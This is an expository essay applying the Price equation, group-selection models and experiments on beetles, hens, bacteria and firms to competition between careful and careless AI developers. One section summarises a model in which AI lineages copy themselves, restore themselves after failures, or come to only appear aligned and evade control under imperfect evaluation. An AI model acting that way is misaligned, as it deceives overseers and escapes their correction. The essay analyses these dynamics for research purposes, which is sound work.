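If a developer has no room to grow, the overall careful share may fall even when the developer keeps the whole benefit of its reputation. Frank points out that when limited space or resources hold all groups to roughly the same output, there is little selection between them and selection within them dominates. Suppose A keeps its whole reputational benefit, but a shortage of chips lets each developer serve exactly 140 units at the end of the period, so A cannot serve the extra customers its reputation attracts. If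 the shortage does not change the proportions of careful and careless use within each developer, careful use makes up 78.0% of A and 17.2% of B, and the overall careful share falls to 47.6%.

### Retraining and new policies

If a developer retrains a careful version to be careless, the use that depended on it undergoes transmission change, meaning that its trait changes without it having grown more slowly. In the original example, if A's managers convert a tenth of its careful use to careless at the end of the period, this affects eight of the original units. Each has grown by a factor of 1.6 and changes its trait from 1 to 0, so the transmission term is −(8 × 1.6)/200 = −0.064. This outweighs the 0.040 from selection, so the careful share falls to 48.3% instead of rising to 52.9%.

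If a new law made every developer convert some careless versions to careful ones, the transmission term would be positive. If the conversion came at the end of the period, the selection terms for that period would stay the same. The conversion could still affect later selection by changing how much developers differ.

Figures for whole developers can't separate retraining from selection between a developer's own versions. Frank notes that, seen from the group level, selection inside a group is a transmission bias, because it changes the group's average. In the original example, A's careful share falls from 80% to 78.0% because its careless versions grow faster. It could have fallen by the same amount because A's staff retrained some careful versions. A calculation that uses only developers' growth and careful shares would count the fall as a change within A in both cases. Separating the two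 in the real industry would require data on how much each model version is used, in addition to each developer's safety grades and market share.

Even with those figures, someone would have to choose how to match each later unit with an earlier one, because the equation requires a match but does not specify how to make it. Suppose a developer withdraws a careful version and moves all its users to a careless successor. This is transmission change if one treats the successor as an altered form of the old version, but within-developer selection if one treats it as a competitor that replaced the old version.

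Economists split changes in an industry's productivity in a similar way. The within-firm part is the change at each firm with its market share held fixed, and the between-firm part comes from shifts in market share towards more or less productive firms. Some versions add a part for firms whose productivity and share change together, and there are separate parts for entry and exit. For careful use in the original example, the between-firm part is 5.1 percentage points, which equals the Price equation's between term divided by mean fitness, and the rest is −2.3 points. The within-firm part does not distinguish a firm that improves its products from one whose better products outsell its others, so it combines transmission change with selection inside the firm.

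Entry is harder to fit into the Price equation than exit. A developer that closes has a growth factor of zero. Suppose instead that a new developer arrives with 20 units of careful use, raising the careful share at the end of the original example from 52.9% to 56.0%. Those units have no predecessor at the start of the period, so the equation can't include them unless one assigns them a parent. If a new laboratory's founders all came from A, A might be a reasonable parent. For other new companies, a separate entry term is probably more accurate.

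### Contextual analysis

The Price equation's between term can also mislead about causes. It is positive even when some herds grow faster only because they contain more fast deer. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, notes that most biologists would not call this group selection.

Heisler and Damuth proposed a different split in 1987, using a method from the social sciences called contextual analysis. It predicts each individual's fitness from both its own trait and its group's average trait. The individual part of selection is the effect of an individual's own trait, holding the group average fixed, times the total variance of the trait. The group part is the effect of the group average, holding the individual's trait fixed, times the variance between groups. For the deer, the group part is zero, because the herd's average speed adds nothing to a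 prediction that already includes the deer's own speed.

The two methods divide the changes in the AI examples differently, although their totals always agree.

| Case | Final careful share | Price: between developers | Price: within developers | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the benefit | 52.9% | 0.072 | −0.032 | 0.090 | −0.050 |
| Both developers share the benefit | 46.4% | −0.018 | −0.032 | 0 | −0.050 |
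| Developer keeps the benefit, but chips limit growth | 47.6% | 0 | −0.033 | 0.019 | −0.052 |

When both developers share the benefit, contextual analysis shows no group selection. A grows more slowly than B only because more of its units are careful, and being careful slows a unit's growth. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, an empirical study of mating aggression, used contextual analysis to avoid mistaking such by-products of individual selection for selection on groups.

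The chip shortage causes the opposite problem. Contextual analysis gives a positive group part even though A and B grow equally, which makes it seem odd to say that selection favours A. The group part is positive because a unit of either type grows faster in A than in B, since most of its competitors for A's limited chips are slow-growing careful units. Biologists call this soft selection. Okasha generally preferred contextual analysis but later argued that the Price split was better for soft selection. Bourrat (2016) replied that neither method is adequate there.

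Okasha has the stronger argument about causes. But Gardner objects that contextual analysis still takes the individual as the unit of selection, so it does not measure group selection in the traditional sense. The Price split is better for measuring how much of a change came from some developers outgrowing others, and contextual analysis is better for predicting whether a given model version would grow faster at a more careful developer.

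### What an identity cannot establish

The Price equation holds for any set of figures from two periods, once someone has matched later units with earlier ones. Critics think this makes it easy to read too much into its terms. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that the terms have a meaningful interpretation only under restrictive assumptions about what determines fitness, and that overlooking this has done "real damage" to research on social evolution.

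In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, the economist Matthijs van Veelen demonstrates the difficulty with artificial data. He generated offspring for a population in which fitness rose with the square of a trait, with no linear term. Fitting a straight line gave a linear coefficient of 0.984, although the true value was zero. The Price equation based on that line still held exactly, and the sign of the coefficient gave the right direction of selection. But the coefficient did not describe how the trait affected fitness, and it would have changed if the population's make-up had changed.

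The two-developer example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the benefit of a careful reputation depends on the square of a developer's careful share, perhaps because customers trust a company only when nearly all its products are careful. With A at 80% and B at 20%, the benefits are 0.64 and 0.04 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The gap is 0.6 in both cases, so the selection terms are identical and both analyses give *b* = 1.0. Now suppose A is 50% careful and B is 0% careful. Careful use rises from 25% to 27.1% if the benefit is proportional to the careful share, but falls to 24.4% if it depends on the square. Someone who measured *b* in the first situation could easily make the wrong prediction for the second.

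van Veelen concludes that there are many Price-like equations and many versions of Hamilton's rule, and that researchers should choose among them by finding which model of fitness fits the data. The classical rule is suitable when the effects on fitness are linear and independent of each other. The original two-developer example meets that requirement because its growth rule was invented to be linear. For real developers, the shape of the relationship between safety and growth would have to come from evidence.

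Gardner does not dispute that the equation is an identity. Van Veelen and colleagues had compared it to telling a football team to win by scoring more goals than the other side, and Gardner answers that someone learning the game needs to know exactly that. This is a good defence of the equation as a definition, but a forecast needs more. Price himself had doubts by 1973. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he told Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population.

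The between-developer term also includes luck, which matters most when there are few developers. Gardner describes a version of the equation that removes luck by replacing actual fitness with expected fitness, but nobody observes expected fitness directly.

### Whether levels can really conflict

In the original example, selection between developers favours careful use and selection within them opposes it. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, questions whether we should picture these as two forces pulling in opposite directions. If a group consists entirely of its members, its properties depend on theirs, so selection on groups cannot be fully independent of selection on members. He also considers a weaker kind of independence, in which the strength of selection at one level could change without affecting its strength at the other. He argues that neither the Price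 split nor contextual analysis provides even this, and proposes a different split that does.

His argument applies well to the use of AI models, since the total use of a developer's models is the sum of the use of each version. It applies less clearly to other kinds of success. A developer's ability to give rise to new companies, for example, may depend more on its staff, money and data centres than on how many people use its models.

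The definition of conflict as a trait gaining share at one level and losing it at another still holds despite this criticism, because it describes results and does not require separate forces. But the dependence between levels matters to anyone who wants to change those results. Suppose A's managers try to stop careful versions from losing ground inside the company by limiting careless versions to the careful versions' growth factor of 1.6. Selection against careful use inside A disappears, but A's growth factor also falls from 1.64 to 1.60, and the between term drops from 0.072 to 0.066. The policy still helps in this case, as the overall careful share reaches 53.6% instead of 52.9%.

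## Mathematical models of competing groups and racing developers

The Price equation can break a past change into parts, but predicting a future change requires a rule for how developers' choices affect their success. Researchers have proposed several such rules, in models that range from a race between single teams to populations of groups that grow, split and disappear. None of these models takes its payoffs from data on AI companies, so each shows only what follows from its assumptions.

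### A race between single teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

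Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. These effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, the team chooses full safety.

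Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge adds danger because it lets teams judge when a risk is worth taking. A leader that can see a close runner-up has to cut safety to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add danger too, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

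The teams in this race face competitive pressure but not selection, since no team grows, founds another or gets copied. The Price equation would count the whole fall in safety as transmission change. Low enmity (*e*) is the closest the model comes to making teams a group, since a team with *e* = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own and has no reason to take risks. Lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk with five teams from 60% to 20% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper therefore recommends building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, but it does not estimate *e* or μ for real developers.

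### A race in which developers copy the winners

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds selection. In its simulated population, 100 developers race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever earns more. Safe developers pay a cost *c* in each round. Unsafe ones skip the cost and work *s* times as fast (*s* is now speed), but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. A monitor may also catch them, and they then earn nothing that round. Conditional developers start safe, then copy their rival's last move.

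In a short race, the final prize matters far more than what a developer earns along the way. The table shows average winnings per round for s = 1.5 and p = 0.6, in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A developer does better by working unsafely whether its rival is safe or unsafe, yet two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently.

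The dilemma exists only for some levels of risk. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p)s against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s. Imitation favours safety only if safety earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires 1/2 > 3(1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, the dilemma therefore exists when p is between about 0.33 and 0.78.

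When the risk is above 0.78, developers choose safety even without regulation, so a rule requiring it changes little. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe work spreads even though all developers would earn more if everyone were safe, so regulation helps. Below 0.33, unsafe work spreads and also earns developers the most, so regulation would reduce their earnings. With more than two developers in each race, the middle range grows and the high-risk range where developers choose safety without regulation disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who finishes first.

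In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and the result can reverse. For this case, Han and colleagues use a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and s = 1.5. If p = 0.2 and monitors catch unsafe work half the time, two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 1.2 each. When a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, the safe developer earns 1.8 and the unsafe one 0.96, largely because the safe developer gets the whole market whenever monitors catch its rival. Safety is the better choice against either kind of rival, so it spreads, although developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

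That conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. A variant of the model spreads the setback across everyone in the race, which leaves the thresholds unchanged in short races, but it still excludes people outside the race. If an unsafe product harms the public, regulation could help over a much wider range of risks than 0.33 to 0.78.

Han and colleagues use a model because, they say, data on the AI race are hard to get. People later played a two-person version of it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Neither study includes competing groups, and in both, a safe practice can spread only if it benefits the developer that adopts it.

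### Groups that grow and split

In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006), Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak model a population divided into *m* groups of at most *n* members. Each cooperator gives up *c* of its own payoff to provide a benefit *b*, which the other members of its group share. Individuals with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and their offspring stay in the group. When a group grows beyond *n* members, it occasionally splits in two, and a randomly chosen group is eliminated to keep the number of groups at *m*. If the group doesn't split, one of its members dies. Groups of cooperators grow faster and so split more often, which means that producing more individuals (MLS1) leads directly to producing more groups (MLS2).

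Their result is that selection favours cooperation if

b/c > 1 + n/m.

"Favours" here means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators. The benefit must exceed three times the cost when there are five groups of ten, but only 1.1 times the cost when there are a hundred groups of ten.

The rule assumes that selection is weak, that groups rarely split, that nobody moves between groups, and that *n* and *m* are both large. Five is not a large number of groups, so the example needs checking. A lone cooperator has to succeed in two stages. It must first take over its own group, where it is at a disadvantage, and its group's descendants must then replace the other groups, where they have an advantage. When selection is weak, the disadvantage in the first stage is proportional to (n − 1)c + b, and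 the advantage in the second to (m − 1)(b − c). Cooperation is favoured when the second quantity is larger, which gives

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).

The two formulas nearly agree for a hundred groups. For five groups of ten members, the required ratio is about 4.3 instead of 3, and with only two groups no ratio is high enough.

Suppose five developers each have ten model versions, and a careful version helps its developer's other versions by improving the company's reputation. If careful versions had to spread one at a time, the benefit to the other versions would have to be more than 4.3 times the disadvantage to the careful version itself. If selection among versions were strong, a lone careful version would almost never get through the first stage.

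Developers can skip that stage, because managers can make all ten versions careful at once. The condition then reduces to b > c, since only competition between developers remains. In this model, a company-wide policy therefore helps careful use far more than a better reputation for individual careful versions would. The policy also has to last, because a single careless version that slips past it starts with an advantage inside the company.

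Traulsen and Nowak derived their rule for an abstract population and did not fit it to any real one. Applying it to AI would require measuring the growth effects *b* and *c* and counting how often developers give rise to new ones.

### When using AI well benefits the group

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, by Qiankun Zhong and colleagues, models competing groups of people who use AI. In every generation, each person tries to match the most skilled member of their group. Most fall short, but a few do better, and the next generation tries to match the best of them. The average shortfall is α, and β measures how much the results vary. AI reduces both, and reduces them more when people let it produce the work (substitution) than when they use it for suggestions (complementary use).

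Lower α helps the individual learner. The group benefits from higher β because its progress depends on a few unusually good results. On average, a learner ends up at −α + 0.58β relative to the best predecessor, and the best of *N* learners at −α + β(0.58 + ln N). In an illustrative case with 1,000 learners, α = 1 and β = 0.5 without AI. Complementary use reduces α by 20% and β by 50%, and substitution reduces them by 30% and 75%. The average learner then ends up 0.71 below the best predecessor without AI, 0.66 below with complementary use and 0.63 below with substitution. The best learner ends up 2.74 above without AI, 1.07 above with complementary use and 0.24 above with substitution. In this case, substitution is best for the average learner and using no AI is best for the group, with complementary use in between for both.

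In a single population, everyone learns from the same best person, so people who use substitution benefit from the variety that others produce. Variety is then a public good, and substitution takes over. With separate groups, people learn skills only from their own group, so a group that loses its variety falls behind. People still occasionally compare themselves with outsiders and adopt the AI habits of those who are more skilled, so the better group's habit spreads without any group splitting or dying.

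Zhong and colleagues ran several simulations with different settings:

| Simulation | Runs | Complementary use reduces α and β by | Substitution reduces α and β by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate populations, each with 10% early adopters of one habit | 100 | 20% and 5% | 50% and 50% | Complementary use ahead after 18 generations |
| 1,000 people in three groups, 85% of contacts within the group | 1 | 20% and 40% | 20% and 50% | Complementary use takes over |
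| Varying share of contacts within the group | 100 | 20% and 50% | 30% and 75% | Complementary use takes over only above about 90% |

In the run with three groups, one group started without AI, one with 10% early adopters of complementary use, and one with 10% early adopters of substitution. When the simulation removed the boundaries between groups, substitution won instead. But in the values printed for this run, both habits reduce α equally, although the model requires substitution to reduce it more. With equal reductions, substitution has no advantage to offset its lower variety, even for an individual. Either the printed values contain a mistake or the run does not show a conflict between levels.

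The sweep in the last row is better evidence because its settings do give substitution an advantage for the individual. Complementary use won only with a stronger boundary than the 85% used in the single run. With weaker boundaries, it sometimes spread by chance, but substitution later replaced it. The paper acknowledges that the model lacks strong quantitative validation. Experiments suggest that AI makes people's work more alike, but nobody has measured α and β over generations of learners or established how much contact between real organisations corresponds to 10%.

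### Firms of people and AI agents

Michael Harré's *From Firms to Computation* places people and AI agents together inside firms. It extends the Price equation to

w̄Δπ̄ = Cov(W, Π) + E[Cov(wₕ, πₕ)] + E[Cov(wₐ, πₐ)] + E[Cov(wₕ, πₐ)] + E[Cov(wₐ, πₕ)],

where π is performance, *w* is fitness (such as growth in budget, staff or influence), and the subscripts stand for humans and AI agents. *W* and Π are the values for whole groups. The first three terms describe selection between groups, among people and among AI agents. The last two are cross terms. One is positive if people who work with high-performing AI agents gain influence, and the other if AI agents spread because capable people use them.

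The cross terms are a useful idea because an AI agent's success may depend on who works with it. But they follow exactly from the ordinary equation only if each unit is a pair of one person and one AI agent, and the pair's fitness and performance are sums over its two members. If people and AI agents count as separate units, the equation needs a different term for the average difference between the two kinds. The equation also has no term for transmission change, so it leaves out retraining, which may be the main way AI agents change. Harré lists measuring the cross terms in real organisations as an open question.

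A second part of the paper shows how rules can change which behaviour benefits individuals most. It draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who identified eight principles common to communities that manage shared resources well, including clear boundaries, monitoring, a say for those affected and penalties that rise with repeated offences. Harré applies the principle of rising penalties to a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get one year in jail each, and two who defect get two years each. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other gets three years. Defecting therefore saves a player one year, whatever the other does.

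The model can add a penalty of λ years for each defection already on a player's record. With λ = 0.4, a player with two earlier defections still saves 0.2 years by defecting again, but a player with three loses 0.2 years. Once the penalty exceeds one year, cooperation is the better choice against either kind of player. The record could also fade with time, so that an early mistake does not count against a player permanently.

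Rules also compete in this model, and a rule spreads among firms if the performance it produces, minus the cost of running it, is above average. Harré includes monitoring, enforcement and coordination in that cost. A rule against conduct that damages the firm can therefore spread, but a rule that protects only outsiders adds a cost without improving the firm's measured performance. The communities Ostrom studied, by contrast, had a stake in the fishery or pasture that their rules protected.

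Harré illustrates the theory with algorithmic trading, automated scheduling at Amazon, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, and lobster fishing in Maine. In Maine, groups of fishers defend informal territories first with warnings, then by damaging traps, and finally by exclusion. These cases show Ostrom's principles in practice, but they do not estimate any term of the Price equation. Harré describes Amazon's abandonment of its scheduling system as negative selection against rules that violate the principles. In the Price equation, however, if a single company dropped a practice while its competitors neither gained nor lost ground, this would be transmission change at the level of companies.

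### People as the source of selection

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* treats people as part of the environment that selects AI systems. The groups in its model are lineages of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure and can therefore all fail at once. An aligned system uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed one uses all of them to copy itself. If the help merely makes humanity richer, every lineage benefits from the extra resources, but only the helpful ones give up any of their own. Selection then works against helping, as it does when one developer uses its own resources to build trust that benefits the whole industry.

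Aligned AI systems can spread if people restore them first after a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-directed systems multiply by 1.5 in a normal year and aligned ones by 1.3. In one year out of ten, a shared failure strikes, and people then restore 80% of aligned systems but only 5% of self-directed ones. Over ten years, a self-directed lineage grows by a factor of 1.9 and an aligned one by 8.5. A lineage whose systems are equally likely to be of either kind grows by 8.8, so selection can favour a mixture. But if people could not tell the two kinds apart and restored 42.5% of each, the self-directed lineage would grow by a factor of 16.3 and the aligned one by 4.5.

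Human judgement plays the same role here as customers' ability to recognise careful developers, and it can deteriorate. Evaluating AI systems takes effort, and people who make no effort still benefit if others keep the systems helpful. Selection among people can therefore work against evaluation, even though evaluation favours helpful AI. AI systems that learn to restore themselves also gain less from helping. Penalties are an alternative, but if evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties may favour systems that only appear aligned or that evade control. Even where some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from declining.

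The paper derives these thresholds mathematically and does not estimate them. Its reasoning only partly applies to current AI development, because companies now decide which systems to restore mainly by commercial value. A profitable system that harms outsiders would probably be among the first restored.

### What keeps groups different

Migration between groups, like copying between developers, reduces the differences that selection between groups depends on. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, if an average of *z* members of each group move to other groups in the time it takes a group to split, the condition becomes b/c > 1 + z + n/m when there are many large groups. With a hundred groups of ten, two migrants per group raise the required ratio from 1.1 to 3.1. Engineers who change employers could have a similar effect in AI development.

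Splitting increases the differences between groups, provided the new groups start out uniform. A laboratory whose founders all share one view of safety adds to the differences between developers, while one that hires evenly from the whole industry does not. Penalties for careless work also preserve these differences by keeping a mostly careful company from gradually becoming mixed.

Differences between groups may still do little to favour cooperation if similar groups compete mainly with each other. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, compare two versions of a model in which groups are arranged in a ring. A successful group's offspring can displace any group in the first version, but almost always displace a neighbour in the second. Offspring groups settle nearby and neighbours exchange members, so cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbours.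 When competition is local, cooperative groups therefore compete with groups that are harder to outgrow, and when they succeed, they tend to displace other cooperative groups. As a result, with more than three groups, cooperation always needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost under local competition. The difference in the required ratio is small when migration is very rare or very common, but can be large in between.

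Most models of group selection assume that every group competes equally with every other, and Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that empirical estimates based on this assumption are too optimistic. The assumption is also doubtful for AI companies. If former employees of a careful laboratory start another careful laboratory, and both sell mainly to banks and hospitals that insist on safety, the new laboratory may take most of its customers from the original one and few from careless developers.

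## Experiments on group selection in animals, microbes and workplaces

The models of competing groups rely on assumptions about how groups form, how much their members mix and how strongly the groups compete. In a laboratory, researchers can set these conditions and measure the results. Biologists have done so since the 1970s with beetles, hens and bacteria. Economists have looked for similar effects among workers, though they have much less control over the conditions.

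### Wade's flour beetles

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade kept separate laboratory populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Every 37 days he counted the adults in each and founded new populations, using beetles from the largest populations in one treatment and from the smallest in another. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the populations selected for high numbers averaged 178 adults and those selected for low numbers averaged 20.

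Wade also kept control populations without choosing among them. Their average size fell from over 200 adults to about 50 in the same nine rounds, and he attributed the fall to selection within each population. Flour beetles eat each other's eggs and pupae, which feeds the cannibal and removes future competitors but shrinks the population.

The figure of 178 is more than three times the controls' final size but below their starting size. Selection between populations therefore seems mostly to have prevented a decline that selection within them would otherwise have caused.

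### Muir's hens

In 1982 the poultry geneticist William Muir began selectively breeding White Leghorn hens to live in shared cages, where hens often injure and kill each other. He housed the daughters of each rooster together and either bred from the whole family or rejected all of it. Muir (1996) reported in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* that annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Most of the improvement came by the third generation.

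Annual output rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen placed in a cage, including hens that died early. The laying rate rose from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred days, but survival increased more, from an average of 169 days of the year to 348. At the old laying rate, the longer survival alone would have raised output to about 181 eggs.

Muir compared these hens with an unselected control line kept in single cages, where 9.1% died each year. By the sixth generation, the selected hens in shared cages were no more likely to die than the control hens living alone. He concluded that breeders might no longer need to trim hens' beaks. But because the control hens lived alone, the comparison does not show how unselected hens would have done in shared cages by that time. Better care could explain part of the fall in deaths, but probably not most of it, because the fall was so large.

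### Why choosing the best layers can fail

*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains why breeding from the best individual layers works less well for an egg producer than breeding from the best groups. The most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive, and they do well partly by harming the others.

In an invented example, a peaceful hen in a cage of nine lays 200 eggs a year. A hen that pecks lays 20 more, but each of her eight cage mates lays 5 fewer. A lone pecker therefore lays 220 eggs while her cage mates lay 195 each, and a breeder who keeps the best individual layers will keep her. Once every hen pecks, each gains 20 eggs and loses 40, so each lays 180. A breeder who compares whole cages would see 1,800 eggs from a peaceful cage, 1,780 from a cage with one pecker and 1,620 from a cage full of them, and would breed from the peaceful one.

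*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment on two lines of Japanese quail. Researchers bred one line for genes that raised a bird's own weight, and the other for genes that raised weight after accounting for their effects on cage mates. Over 23 cycles of selection, birds in the second line became heavier by about half a gram per hatch. The first line gained no weight, and its deaths rose by about 0.3 per hatch. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that Charles Goodnight found a similar contrast in the plant *Arabidopsis*. Leaf area responded when he selected groups of plants but not when he selected single plants.

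A developer could make the egg producer's mistake with AI agents that work in teams. If one agent gets a high score by finishing quickly and leaving errors for the others to fix, keeping the agents with the highest individual scores would make the teams worse. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* makes the same argument about scientists, whose employers usually judge them individually, and recommends evaluating the groups they work in.

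### Bacteria that share a public good

Wade and Muir picked the winning groups themselves, whereas in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, by Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), the winners were the groups that grew most. The experiment used two engineered strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, producers and nonproducers. Producers make a signalling molecule that switches on resistance to an antibiotic. The molecule passes freely through cell membranes, so it also protects nonproducers in the same culture, which grow faster because they do not use resources to make it.

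In each of 21 trials, the researchers mixed the strains in 12 proportions, from no producers to all producers, and grew them in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Nonproducers outgrew producers in every mixed culture, but cultures that began with more producers became much denser. The researchers then pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures, so denser cultures supplied more cells. In the 19 trials where they measured the pool, the producers' overall share had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The producers' share fell within each mixed culture but rose overall, which is Simpson's paradox, as in the example of the two AI developers.

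The researchers had created those differences between cultures by hand, so they next let chance create them. They diluted an even mixture of the strains so heavily that each of 288 small wells received only a few founding cells. The cells multiplied without the antibiotic, then spent 12 hours with it, and the researchers pooled all the wells. Producers gained share overall if the wells had few enough founders, because chance makes wells with fewer founders differ more. With *n* randomly drawn founders per well, an average of 1/*n* of the variation lies between wells, which is half of it with two founders and 0.5% with 200.

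Chuang and colleagues then repeated the cycle, with an average of two to three founders per well. Producers rose from 10% of the population to more than 95% in five rounds.

Without this regrouping, producers have no lasting advantage, because they keep losing share wherever the two strains grow together. The producers' overall gain also disappears if each round lasts until the cultures stop growing, because a culture that began with 20% producers then ends up about as large as one that began with 80%. A shortage of chips had the same effect on the careful developer in the earlier example.

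Pooling all 288 wells did not weaken selection between groups, because it came after each round of growth and the next dilution created new differences between wells. Mixing cells between wells while the antibiotic was present could have weakened that selection by letting nonproducers benefit from producers in other wells.

### Competition between firms and trust among workers

Cultural group selection extends these ideas to human norms. A norm that helps its group compete with others can spread because the group outgrows them, attracts their members or inspires imitation. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele treat firms as the groups. Employees often have to put in effort that mainly helps colleagues, and market competition forces badly performing firms to close. If the theory is right, people whose firms face stronger competition should be more cooperative.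 As a proxy for cooperativeness, the economists used a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted.

In US data on 614 workers from 2004, workers were 1.9 percentage points more likely to be trusting for every additional 10% of their industry's sales that came from outside its 50 largest firms. Many things could explain that correlation, so the economists also looked at how trust changed when competition did. From the 1970s on, US states lifted restrictions on banks at different times. This made credit easier to get and led to more new firms. After a state let in banks from other states, trust hardly changed for three years and then began to rise. The economists' preferred estimate is a rise of 1.6 percentage points a year.

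A German survey followed the same people for years, so it gives better evidence than state averages of whether the workplace affects trust. Workers became more trusting when they moved to more competitive industries and less trusting when they moved to less competitive ones. According to ProSocial World (2021), an organisation that promotes multilevel selection theory, moving from an industry with three firms to one with four raises trust by about 4 percentage points.

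The economists then ran an experiment in Paris. In each of 19 rounds, two strangers received 10 euros each and chose how much to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.5 and split it equally, so a player got back only 75 cents of each euro contributed. The median contribution began at about 2 euros and ended well below 1. In a competitive version, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair. The median in this version began just below 5 euros and stayed above 6 for most of the game. Afterwards, 67% of the players in the competitive version said that people can be trusted, compared with 51% in the original version. High contributions by rivals raised a player's trust as much as high contributions by partners did, although the rivals' contributions could cost the player money. Francois and colleagues infer that players were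 learning what other people are like, not just feeling pleased to have earned more.

All four results fit cultural group selection, but none of them is a direct observation of it. The surveys do not record whether firms with cooperative staff outgrew other firms. In the experiment, no pair could outgrow another, because the experimenters formed new pairs after every round. The competitive rule also changed which choice earned more. Under it, if everyone else contributed 10 euros, a player who did the same left with 15, while one who contributed nothing left with 10. In the Price equation, the players' response would count as transmission change, since the same people behaved differently under a different rule. Francois and Van Ypersele had themselves explained a similar pattern in an earlier paper, *Doux commerces*, by the incentives that competition creates.

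The working paper called its evidence "strongly consistent" with theories of cultural group selection. *The origins of human prosociality*, the version published in 2018, drops the word "strongly", and this weaker claim is closer to what the studies can support.

### The dispute over cultural group selection

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts the psychological assumptions behind many versions of cultural group selection theory. In those versions, people conform to their group's norms and punish violators, which keeps each group's behaviour stable and different from its neighbours'. Smith argues that people instead appear to evaluate norms and institutions and shape them in their own interest. Cooperation might then last because it benefits those who cooperate, without groups having to outcompete each other.

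Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew asked 759 members of four herding peoples in Kenya about their norms and their willingness to cooperate with members of other groups. They were more willing to cooperate with groups whose norms resembled their own, as the theory of cultural group selection predicts. Arizona State University's *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) presents this as confirmation of the theory. However, people might prefer partners whose rules they understand, which would produce the same pattern without selection between groups.

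A more general reply is that deliberate design and selection can work together. Even if people write rules to suit themselves, some groups end up with better rules and may grow faster as a result. Smith's criticism still seems right about companies, whose managers deliberately write rules and revise them when they stop working.

### What the researchers arranged

The three animal and microbe experiments had the same conditions in common, but in each case researchers arranged most of them.

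| | Differences between groups | Mixing | How selection reached the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour beetles | Arose by chance among separate populations | None between populations | Wade chose which populations founded new ones |
| Hens | One rooster's daughters in each cage | None between cages | Muir bred from whole families or rejected them |
| Bacteria | A few random founders in each well | None during growth, complete afterwards | Wells with more producers grew more |

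*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, a study of quail, gives a similar list of conditions. Selection between groups works best when groups are small, rarely exchange members and consist of close relatives, and when no survivor of a failed group breeds in a new one. Most biologists think this combination is rare in nature. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* cites a review by Goodnight, which found that selection between groups had been effective in every laboratory experiment. This finding is compatible with the biologists' view, because the experiments refute the idea that selection between groups is too weak to work at all but cannot show how often the right conditions arise in nature.

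Managers at an AI developer can build teams of agents that differ from each other, separate the teams during a trial, and then keep or drop each team as a whole. Muir's method therefore carries over fairly directly there.

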